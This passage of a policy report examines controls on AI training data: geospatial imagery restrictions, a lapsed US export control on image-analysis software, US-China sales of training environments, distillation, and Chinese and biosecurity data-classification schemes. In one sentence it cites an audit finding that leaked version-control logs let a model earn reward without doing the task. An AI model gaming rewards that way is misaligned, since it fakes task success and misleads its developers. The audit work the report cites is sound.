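The formula works for imagery bought to find out what is happening at a place. It would work less well for training data, because a developer collecting examples of fighter aircraft can use pictures that are an hour or five years old, and can choose airfields that nobody considers sensitive. Each order might look harmless even if the whole collection could train a good detector. A version for datasets would need to account for how many examples of a military object the customer already has and how closely they resemble images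 from the sensor on a likely weapon.

### RAND's search for dangerous maps

Officials can apply all these rules without evidence that the restricted pictures would help anyone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and databases from their websites, with little guidance. The agency that analyses satellite imagery for the military and the US Geological Survey then asked RAND, a research organisation, how much such information would help an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarises the answer.

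The researchers began by working through a series of imagined attacks on power stations, military bases, monuments and other sites, separating the information an attacker needs to choose a target from the information needed to plan the attack. Information for choosing a target is abundant. Anyone can find out where an airport is, for example. Planning an attack requires details such as the position of the control room and the habits of the guards. Public maps rarely show these, and an attacker would do better to watch the site, read an engineering textbook or talk to someone who has worked there.

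Next, they searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programmes that published geographic information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive about an important site. They judged whether each one would be useful to an attacker and whether it was unique, meaning the same information wasn't readily available elsewhere. To check uniqueness, they looked at more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

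Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets, at most 37, seemed useful. Fewer than 1 percent, at most six, were both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those from public view. None was essential to an attack. The team had deliberately picked the most worrying datasets, so these shares were presumably even lower among all federal maps.

RAND's full study, *Mapping the Risks*, includes the example of Houchin, an oil platform off the Californian coast. A federal agency had published a map of the platform's location, but so had the local county and a commercial publisher of nautical charts. Removing the federal map would not have hidden the location, and sailors need to know it to avoid hitting the platform.

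If a dataset is both useful and unique, the study's third test compares the expected security benefit of restricting it with the losses to everyone else who uses it. Baker and colleagues admit that this comparison is rough. Economists have since estimated the value of some open imagery, such as the US government's Landsat pictures, but there is still no good way to estimate the cost of an attack that might not happen.

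The study has weaknesses as a guide to restricting training data. Its usefulness ratings were based on expert judgment, not experiments. The ratings also depend on the kind of attacker. A terrorist who can't find the plans of one building can choose another or use a bigger bomb, so withholding any single map achieves little. An army that needs to recognise a particular missile launcher can change its plans much less easily. Most importantly, the team had no time to consider sensitive information that could be created by combining many sources, which is much of what training a model does.

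Even so, officials took up the tests quickly. Baker and Lachman gave a presentation that May to the committee that coordinates federal mapping (FGDC 2004). In 2005 the committee issued guidelines that turned the tests into a sequence of questions for agencies. An agency that didn't create the data should follow the instructions of whoever did. Otherwise it has to ask whether the data would help someone choose a target or plan an attack, whether that information is hard to get elsewhere, and whether the danger outweighs the public benefit. It may withhold something only if all three answers are yes. Even then, before restricting access, it should consider changing the data, for example by deleting the column that gives the position of a plant's control room and publishing the rest.

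Deleting a column works well for map data, where the dangerous detail is often a small addition to a useful product. It would not work for toxicity data, because drug makers need the same information that makes the data dangerous.

### Pictures of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with strikes on Israel and on American bases in the Gulf. The satellite company Planet photographs most of the Earth's land every day. Journalists used its pictures to report damage that governments hadn't acknowledged and to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people.

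On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. Five days later it lengthened the delay to two weeks and extended it to cover all of Iran. According to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Planet told customers on April 4 that it would withhold images of the region taken since March 9 until the war ended, because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so. Planet said it would release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

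KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site, emphasises that officials requested the restrictions and did not order them. Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but it was already restricting imagery of parts of the Middle East under its own policy. The analyst Ollie Ballinger argued in an opinion article that a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a company's largest customer (summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026). A request also leaves outsiders with no order to challenge in court.

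The restrictions went well beyond American bases, covering Gaza and southern Lebanon. Apollo Mapping, an imagery reseller, told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images even of some places in Europe and North America. The restrictions have since eased. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, and in October Apollo Mapping described the closed zones as much smaller. But in late November Militarnyi still called Planet's restoration partial.

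Iran probably didn't lose much. As of May, Columbia Journalism Review had found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, though officials and members of Congress suspected they had. Iran also has its own satellite images, which were good enough for the Washington Post to use. After checking them against older Planet images and free European ones, the Post's reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

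China was another source. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images. One of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. To Vima reports that another, MizarVision, had been posting what it called AI analyses of satellite data, which purported to show the positions of American aircraft carriers. Nobody has established publicly where all its pictures came from. Planet said it had checked and they weren't from its satellites, and Vantor said it doesn't sell to Chinese entities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airbus, the main European seller, did not respond.

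Kevin O'Connell, who worked on the RAND study and later ran the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the restrictions worked. He says competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places once the American companies had stopped. The study had warned in 2004 that restricting information with ready substitutes may improve security little or not at all.

Journalists also found substitutes, but worse ones. Some bought single images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Others used free but less sharp images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites, or estimated damage from radar data. This took time, and Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said independent checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Several reporters described stories they could not pursue at all. An army with its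 own satellites and friendly suppliers can cope with a restriction better than a newsroom can.

A shorter delay might have been a reasonable compromise. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, welcomed Planet's openness about the policy and agreed that enemies shouldn't be able to use commercial images for targeting. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem, and suspected that embarrassment explained the longer restriction. A two-week delay helps protect ships and mobile launchers because they can move in that time. It helps less with a fuel depot, which can't move, although it still stops an attacker from checking promptly whether a missile hit it.

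Delaying the release of satellite images does almost nothing to prevent their use in training. A model can learn to recognise an aircraft carrier from old images, and Planet's hold did not cover those it had collected before March. If MizarVision uses AI to find ships, as it says, a delay would leave it with outdated images to search, but its trained detector would still work.

More restrictions may follow, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). In 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. American companies then noticed more interest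 from governments around the world in having their own satellites. American restrictions become less effective as more of these national satellites are launched.

### A control on the training software

The United States has also tried to control software that trains neural networks to analyse overhead images. In January 2020 the Commerce Department created an export category for it, 0D521. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) limited the category to programs that were "specially designed" for this purpose and had all four features below.

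| What the program does | Why a developer would want it |
|---|---|
| Lets the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, on screen in order to extract examples with and without the object | The network needs labelled examples to learn from |
| Adjusts the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation | A truck seen from above can point in any direction |
| Trains a deep convolutional neural network on the examples | This type of network learns to recognise visual patterns by passing small filters over an image |
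| Uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern | This is the search that a human analyst would otherwise do by eye |

The rule also covered point clouds, which are sets of measured positions that describe the shape of a surface. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decided licence applications case by case. The only other exception was for exports by or to the US government.

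The department didn't explain why it drew the category so narrowly. Part of the reason is probably that 0D521 belongs to a temporary series, where officials can list a newly worrying item at once and work out a permanent entry later. Entries in the series may even identify a product by model number, and the four features read like a description of one particular program. A wider entry would have affected many harmless businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, pointed out that geospatial imagery has commercial uses such as navigation for cars and drones. SPIE, the international optics society, complained in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that even the narrow rule left terms such as "geospatial imagery" and "rotational pattern" undefined.

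This precision made the control easy to avoid. A developer could probably escape it by leaving out the rotation step, or by using one program to label the images and another to train the network. Free software for both jobs was already online, and published software is generally exempt. The third feature also became outdated, because by the end of 2020 researchers had shown that transformers, the type of network behind language models, could classify images about as well as convolutional networks.

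The category didn't cover the labelled images that the program's first feature produces. The entry names only software, and the matching heading for technology, 0E521, is empty in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. A company that needed a licence to send the program to a customer in France could therefore have sent a million labelled pictures of vehicles without one, unless some other control applied. The control covered the wrong item, because an army that wants a detector can replace training software much more easily than good labelled images.

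Entries in the temporary series last a year, and the department can normally extend them only twice. In the meantime, the United States has to ask its partners to adopt the control. It proposed this control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the member states didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control for the second time, until January 6, 2023.

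The control on the imagery software has almost certainly lapsed. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which reproduces the regulations as they stood in June 2026, contains no later extension. It still includes the entry, but it also includes one for an epoxy resin whose expiry date passed in 2016. If the Wassenaar states had adopted the proposal, the Commerce Department would normally have moved the software's entry to the permanent list. The software would still be subject to the Commerce rules, but unlisted items usually need no licence.

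## What are the United States and China doing about transfers of training data?

The American control on imagery software covered the training program but not the labelled pictures. In 2026, American and Chinese politicians and officials began to consider controls on training data itself. The Americans mostly want to stop their own companies from selling data to Chinese laboratories. China's government wants to keep certain Chinese data, and models trained on it, inside the country.

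### What American companies sell

According to King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026), Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing supply data to the leading American laboratories and reportedly to Chinese ones too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises a longer list published on November 11 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The list links nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories, but the evidence varies by company, and some may have sold only ordinary labelling.

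The most specific finding comes from data reviewed by ChinaTalk, which indicated that Mercor sold Alibaba training environments for software engineering. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee made purchases from Mercor, but it did not identify what the employee bought. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

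A guide that Mercor published on September 1 gives some idea of how much such material can improve a model. Mercor trained an Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's success rate at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or about 54 more tasks. This is a large gain from a small dataset, but a seller has an incentive to publish its best result. The guide also compares the trained model only with the same model before training, so a buyer can't tell whether a rival's tasks would have helped as much. The guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

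Nobody has shown that these sales help anyone make a weapon. ChinaTalk pointed out that environments for hacking or biology could be dual-use, but did not establish that any reported sale covered those subjects. It also cautioned that practice at programming doesn't necessarily teach a model to attack computers. The main argument for stopping the trade is therefore the competition between the two countries.

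### How large the trade is

American critics usually say that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Forbes published the estimate after two entrepreneurs told the magazine they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for training environments.

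The $500 million estimate is hard to reconcile with other figures. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026) puts China's core budget for high-end training data at one to two billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). Both estimates could be right if Chinese laboratories also buy much cheaper labelling from American companies in large amounts. But it would be a mistake to treat the whole $500 million as payment for the expert-made environments that worry people in Washington.

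Mercor's accounts also suggest that its share is small. About 2 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news site's response to the New York Post's coverage. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year and was running at $2 billion a year by June. Since sales were growing, second-quarter revenue was probably between $300 million and $500 million. Two percent of that is $6 million to $10 million, or $25 million to $40 million over a year. If the Forbes estimate is correct, other companies must account for more than 90 percent of the trade.

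However, the seller's revenue is a poor guide to how much the buyer gains. A few million dollars buys thousands of tasks at the prices Barber and Denain found, and Mercor needed fewer than two thousand for its demonstration. Forbes also reported that ready-made data may shorten the time Chinese laboratories spend testing training methods. If so, the laboratories are partly buying the results of other people's experiments.

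### Pressure on the sellers

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the New York Post that a firm seeking government business "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI", King reports. In January 2025, the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies that it considers linked to China's armed forces.

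McCaul's condition would be fairly simple to write into government contracts, but it would give officials little influence over a company that doesn't want them. Surge has had only small contracts from the Army and Air Force. Mercor reportedly won its first known government work in July, while AI laboratories provided about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year. Contractors could also still sell to Chinese laboratories that the Pentagon hasn't listed.

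*New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered another warning on October 26, from a report that called the sales a risk to national security and to America's lead in technology. The joint House report followed on November 20. Its main concern is American dependence on cheap Chinese models, as reflected in the title of its announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee put the data sales in the same finding as distillation and treat both as American help for Chinese models.

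In early December, founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two American rivals of Mercor, criticised the company for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's Russian account of a Forbes story. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1 percent of revenue. He rejected the accusation that Mercor helps them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

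The critics compete with Mercor for the same American customers, so they have a commercial reason to raise the matter. Foody's percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because Mercor expected to reach annual revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and 1 percent of that would be $28 million, about as much as the company was earning from China in the spring. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company intends to open an Asian office next year and hopes to win more business from the region, including from Chinese model developers.

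### How the bulk-data rule works

Dagher wrote in September that virtually no laws govern these companies' dealings with Chinese laboratories. He wants the White House to extend a rule that already stops some sales of data to China. The Justice Department wrote the rule, called the Data Security Program, to carry out an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. The rule applies to six countries of concern, including China and Russia. The NIH shut institutions in the same six countries out of its genome archives. The rule can also cover buyers elsewhere, for example a company at least half owned by owners in one of those countries.

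The rule covers several kinds of personal data once the number of Americans in a collection exceeds a threshold. For location data, the threshold is a number of devices.

| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
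| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A seller can't avoid a threshold by splitting an order, because the count includes everything the seller supplied to the same buyer over the previous 12 months. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted records, since a government with other databases may be able to identify the people in them.

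Above the threshold, an American company may not sell or license the data to a covered buyer. It may hire a Chinese supplier or employee who would have access to the data, but only if it meets a set of security requirements. For genomes and the other molecular data, most of these hiring arrangements are forbidden too. When the company sells to a foreign buyer outside the six countries, the contract must forbid resale to them.

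Training data can fall under the rule because of sensitive information it contains incidentally. For example, if 2,000 American doctors record themselves explaining diagnoses, the collection might need review because it contains their voiceprints, though typed versions of the same explanations probably would not. The rule can also apply to models that reveal their training data. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health records it was trained on. Licensing it to a Chinese customer can count as selling the records if the developer knows, or should know, that the customer could extract them.

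But the rule excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", even if the data is a trade secret, and most expert data fits that description. A lawyer's revision of an imaginary contract is therefore exempt, as is a simulated spreadsheet program. The rule is meant to protect Americans from being identified, tracked or blackmailed, not to protect their expertise.

### Dagher's extension

Dagher proposes that the president declare a second emergency, over the supply of "AI development services" to countries of concern. The Justice Department would add a section to the program listing the kinds of data covered, from experts' written reasoning to training environments, and the Chinese developers barred from buying them. Officials would update both lists as the industry changed.

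Companies could not sell directly to a listed developer. Before any other sale, they would have to find out who really owns the customer and what model the data will train. They would be liable if they ignored obvious signs that the data was going to a listed developer.

This rule would cover far more than ordinary export law does. An official wouldn't need to connect a dataset to a missile or a sensor, show that the buyer works for an intelligence service, or measure what the data adds to a model. The rule would forbid selling the simulated spreadsheet to Alibaba, if Alibaba were on the list, because of the kind of product and who is buying it. That makes the rule easy to apply, but officials could also forbid a sale that gives the buyer almost nothing.

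Who buys the tasks would matter more than which model they are used to improve. An American company could still buy tasks to improve an openly available Chinese model for its own use, as Mercor did for its guide. If that company then published the improved weights, the Chinese developer could use them too.

### The exception for informational materials

The existing rule is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress added an exception, known as the Berman Amendment, that bars the president from using the act to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress widened the exception in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The law's examples include publications, photographs and CD-ROMs, so a set of captioned photographs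 or written legal answers would seem to be exempt.

Dagher would get around the exception by regulating the sale of training data as a service. In his account, the seller designs data to a customer's specification and makes more if the model still fails at some task, rather than handing over something like a book. The Treasury's sanctions regulations support this distinction. They apply the exception only to material that is complete when the parties make their deal, so paying a novelist in a sanctioned country for a finished book is allowed, but commissioning a new one may not be. They also give less protection to software that is subject to the Commerce Department's export rules, so training environments should be easier to restrict than plain text.

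But the distinction is weakest for goods that companies make once and sell many times. Forbes described standardised datasets that sellers can offer to several buyers, and the newsletter Roko's Basilisk calls resold datasets the most profitable thing these companies sell. A finished dataset looks much more like a book than commissioned work does. If Dagher's rule covered only custom work, a company could make a set of tasks for an American laboratory and later sell the same files to a Chinese one. If it also covered finished datasets, a seller would have a good argument that the exception protects those datasets.

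Courts have been sceptical of a similar argument. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the 1977 act against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and said that it was restricting only transactions between businesses. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions while the cases continued, reasoning that cutting off those business services would indirectly stop people from exchanging videos and other material. A seller of training data could make the same argument about the expert's written answers. The government would reply that it is restricting paid help for a rival's product, not conversation. That reply seems stronger for a training environment built to order than for a thousand essays by lawyers.

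Congress could avoid the dispute over the 1977 act by passing a separate law, although the First Amendment would still apply to it.

### What a ban would take away

Whether a ban would slow Chinese laboratories depends on what they could use instead. Dagher argues that they have no good substitute. He cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. A co-founder of Z.ai complained in the People's Daily that China's good data is scattered.

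By the autumn, investors were putting a lot of money into changing this. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) describes UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old that was reportedly seeking about $300 million in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. Chinese buyers now pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of how a real user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex office task. At those prices, experienced companies will want to enter the business.

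Some Chinese training data is of poor quality. Z Finance describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. In such orders, the first 5 percent may be carefully labelled to satisfy an inspector, and the rest is padding. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) found that two thirds of the training environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their version-control logs, which record earlier changes to a program. A model could use these leaks to earn the reward without doing the task. CMLKevin and Sun want to start a service that audits such environments, so they benefit if faults seem common, but anyone can inspect the published files.

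Chinese laboratories have begun to screen out bad data suppliers. According to Z Finance, large buyers train models with and without each supplier's data and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't improve the models. Bloomfield and colleagues want much the same experiment for hazardous biological data. Chinese buyers can therefore probably measure how much American data improves their models, which the officials in Washington who would ban its transfer can't do.

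Suppliers elsewhere could fill some of the gap. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reports that Appen, an Australian company, increasingly serves Chinese developers. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that Indian companies will meet growing demand for specialised data. It also describes Sapien, a San Francisco-based company that employs many labellers in China. A rule would have to specify whether such a company's Chinese employees may see the data they make.

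*Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) also suggests limited dependence, at least for the older work of labelling data, where it found that China and the United States largely rely on separate industries. Expert-made environments are newer and much harder to produce, so the American companies' lead should matter more there. A ban would probably delay Chinese laboratories somewhat and raise their costs now, but it would also protect UniPat and its competitors from the companies they most need to catch.

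Even a ban that worked would face objections. Roko's Basilisk points out that the government would be deciding what professional knowledge a citizen may sell abroad. It says no democracy has done this, which is too sweeping, since American arms regulations already restrict what engineers may teach foreigners about weapons. But those regulations concern military work. An accountant who helps a Chinese laboratory build bookkeeping tasks would be surprised to need the government's permission, particularly if she may still teach the same subject to Chinese students.

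American companies' sales of training data to Chinese laboratories may also be useful to the United States. A laboratory that orders more examples of a task reveals that its model does the task badly, so an American supplier can learn much about Chinese progress. But the supplier also knows what OpenAI or Anthropic is trying to improve, and could pass that knowledge on through the products it offers to a Chinese customer.

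The Chinese response to McCaul is that politicians are inventing a threat from a trivial amount of business. 观察者网 accuses the politicians of forcing companies to choose between Chinese customers and government contracts, and of extending restrictions from chips to data and talent. It repeats the Chinese government's position that AI is not the privilege of great powers and should not become a contest between them. The complaint about the size of the business is partly fair in Mercor's case, but the appeal to openness is harder to accept now that Beijing is planning its own controls.

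### Copying instead of buying

A laboratory that can't buy experts' worked answers can get much of the same knowledge through distillation, which means training its own model on a strong model's answers. Dagher cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which finds that China's immature data industry pushes its laboratories towards collecting the outputs of American models. Copying these outputs also saves them the computing power needed to generate answers with their own models.

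If that is right, a ban on data sales would make copying more attractive. Copying is an imperfect substitute because a list of answers doesn't include the simulated office where a model practises or the grader that rewards it. Distillation mostly teaches a model to do what the stronger model already does, while a reliable grader lets it keep improving. But a laboratory can use a strong model to write tasks and mark attempts, and build the environment itself.

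American data companies work in a similar way. According to Dagher, Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on paying to use AI models than on its own employees. Sellers use the models to generate data and judge other models' attempts. A dataset made this way contains some distilled knowledge before any Chinese laboratory sees it. A customer could therefore buy examples partly written by a model it isn't allowed to copy, and officials might miss this if they treated data sales and distillation as separate problems.

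Congress has paid more attention to distillation than to data sales. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* describes an investigation into distillation campaigns and American companies' use of Chinese models. The lawmakers wrote to Airbnb, which had reportedly chosen Alibaba's Qwen over American models for its cost and speed. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee recommended penalizing "illicit extraction" and sharing more information about threats.

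A penalty is attractive because most people would think it wrong for a laboratory to break into a service through thousands of false accounts. A penalty also avoids telling American companies whom they may sell to. But the laboratory would usually be in China, where an American fine is hard to collect, and investigators would first have to show that it controlled the accounts. Anthropic could look for patterns in its own records, while a government would need evidence good enough for outsiders to check.

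In July China's commerce ministry made the same accusation in return, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models while developing their own, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The Allen Institute did this with Olmo 3, but it disclosed the practice and used Chinese models whose licences allow it. Opening false accounts to get round a company's conditions is different. A law that banned all training on foreign models' outputs would cover both practices and would stop a good deal of ordinary American research.

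Training data can also be transferred through theft. Hackers breached Mercor in the spring of 2026, and 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 put the loss at four terabytes. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written the week after the breach, argues that the United States could lose its advantage in specialised data because of poor security at such companies. A rival that steals a dataset pays nothing for it but misses the seller's later corrections and additions. For a government worried about China's access, requiring better security from a few data companies would be less contentious than restricting their customers, and it would also protect the data from other thieves.

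### China's tiers of data

China already has a general law for restricting the movement of data. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires officials to classify data by the harm that could follow if it were leaked, altered or misused. The top tier, core data, concerns national security, the most vital parts of the economy, people's basic welfare or major public interests. The tier below is important data, whose loss could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health, but less seriously. Ministries and local governments draw up the data catalogues for their own fields.

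Companies in China must pass a government security assessment before they send important data abroad. Since 2024, they haven't had to treat data as important unless officials have told them it is or published a notice saying so. This gives companies more certainty than the American export test, which requires them to decide for themselves whether their information is peculiarly responsible for a weapon's performance.

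The law also applies export controls to data that counts as a controlled item, and it allows China to respond in kind when a foreign government discriminates against it in investment or trade related to data. If the United States banned sales of training data, China would therefore already have a legal basis for retaliation.

The tiers classify data by the harm a leak would do, not by its value for training AI. Detailed operating records from the national power grid might well be core data even if they were useless for training a model. Ten thousand expertly written mathematics problems could be very valuable for training and still be ordinary data, because leaking them would endanger no one. The American bulk-data rule has the same gap, since it is also based on the harm a leak would do.

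By early September, China's commerce ministry had reportedly begun to consult Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about restricting the transfer of their key training data abroad. Dagher takes this as evidence that China, too, sees training data as a strategic asset. But consulting three companies is still far from issuing a rule, and the companies may have told the ministry that they need to move data to their own foreign offices. ByteDance in particular does much of its business outside China.

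### Models trained on Chinese data

The October 16 draft catalogue from China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) would control exports of models based on the data used to train them. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), it would ban the export of large models that provide services after training on China's core data. The draft would also restrict models trained on important data by requiring an export licence, but it excludes those in which important data makes up at most 0.1 percent.

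These conditions apply in addition to those based on size, computing power and rank. A model too small to appear in any ranking could be impossible to export because of one dataset used to train it. The underlying files remain subject to the Data Security Law's checks. The draft would stop a company from avoiding those checks by, for example, training a model on power-grid records it could not send abroad and exporting the model instead. The NIH had a similar concern when it told researchers not to share generative models trained on controlled human genomes.

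The allowance for traces is sensible, because a company that collects trillions of words from the web can't be sure that none of it is sensitive. But 0.1 percent of the text in Olmo 3's first stage of training would be about 5.5 billion tokens, enough to fill tens of thousands of books. A company could include a very large collection of important data and stay under the limit if officials measure the share against all the training text, but the same collection would exceed the limit many times over if they measure it against the much smaller amount of text used later in training.

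The share would be difficult to check in any case, because nobody can determine it from the model's weights. The ministry would depend on the exporter's own records, and a foreign buyer could not tell whether the declaration was accurate.

The draft leaves another route open. The ministry told journalists that selling online access to a restricted model doesn't count as exporting it. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad does, although a company can get an automatic licence to install it on its own foreign servers. A foreign laboratory could therefore pay for answers from a restricted Chinese model and train on them, if the seller's terms allowed it or the seller didn't notice. American companies complain of this kind of copying. The ministry mentioned only restricted models, so companies can't assume they may offer foreigners online access to a model trained on core data.

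Some of the draft's other entries are aimed at misuse. They would ban exports of technology that lets AI write and vary malicious code, and of certain technology for working with pathogens. They would also require a licence to export technology that helps find flaws in software. The ministry says that criminals or hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical systems in any country. The Chinese list therefore covers both misuse and the loss of an advantage, concerns that American policy mostly handles through different agencies.

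Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technology in advance, and must also register those already under way. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Patent sales and technology licences to foreign companies count as transfers, as do foreign takeovers of Chinese companies that own the technology. Registration doesn't require the ministry's approval, but it will give officials a record of who wants the technology and what they pay for it. The United States has no such record of what its data companies sell to China, and has to rely on a figure that two entrepreneurs heard from their customers.

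## How could a reviewer judge a dataset or benchmark?

The American proposal to ban data sales and the Chinese draft catalogue would sort training data mainly by who buys it or by how much damage a leak would do. An official could apply either without estimating what a particular dataset would help someone do. The most developed scheme that starts from such an estimate comes from biology. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed it in *Science* in February, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe it more fully in a workshop paper for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Doni Bloomfield teaches law at Fordham University, and Jassi Pannu, the senior author of both papers, works on health security at Johns Hopkins.

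### Five levels of pathogen data

The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | An account, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
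| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: for example, which hosts they infect and whether tests detect them | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: how easily they spread, how ill they make people, and how they resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | For virus families that could cause human pandemics: what makes some variants worse than the known natural strains | Screening of the user beforehand |

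The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers don't correspond. An experiment in a biosafety level 2 laboratory could produce data at any level.

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1, software would monitor for odd behaviour, such as a surge of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks in the data so that officials could trace leaked copies. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing system that also contains decoy records and checks how each user types. Some of this technology isn't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, that learning a person's typing habits takes months, and that keeping sensitive data masked throughout a research project may be impossible.

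Older biosecurity rules mostly rely on lists of dangerous organisms. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, which shares several authors with the data levels, argues against such lists because modern biotechnology can move a trait from one organism to another. Sorting by capability avoids that problem, but predicting what a model will learn is much harder than looking up a name on a list. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an expert board to translate the levels into specific virus families, types of data and quantities, which would again be a kind of list, though a more detailed one.

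In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu guessed that about 99 percent of biological data would stay in the bottom level and that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories or fewer. She had no count to base this on, because nobody tracks such data comprehensively. BDL-1 would affect far more people. Read literally, it covers the new genome of a tomato virus, so a plant scientist would have to require an account for access to that too.

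Requiring an account is a light restriction. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) notes that GISAID, an archive for flu genomes, already asks for an institutional email address. But archives like this support routine disease monitoring around the world, and *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. The case for BDL-1 is also the weakest, because so many viral genomes are already public.

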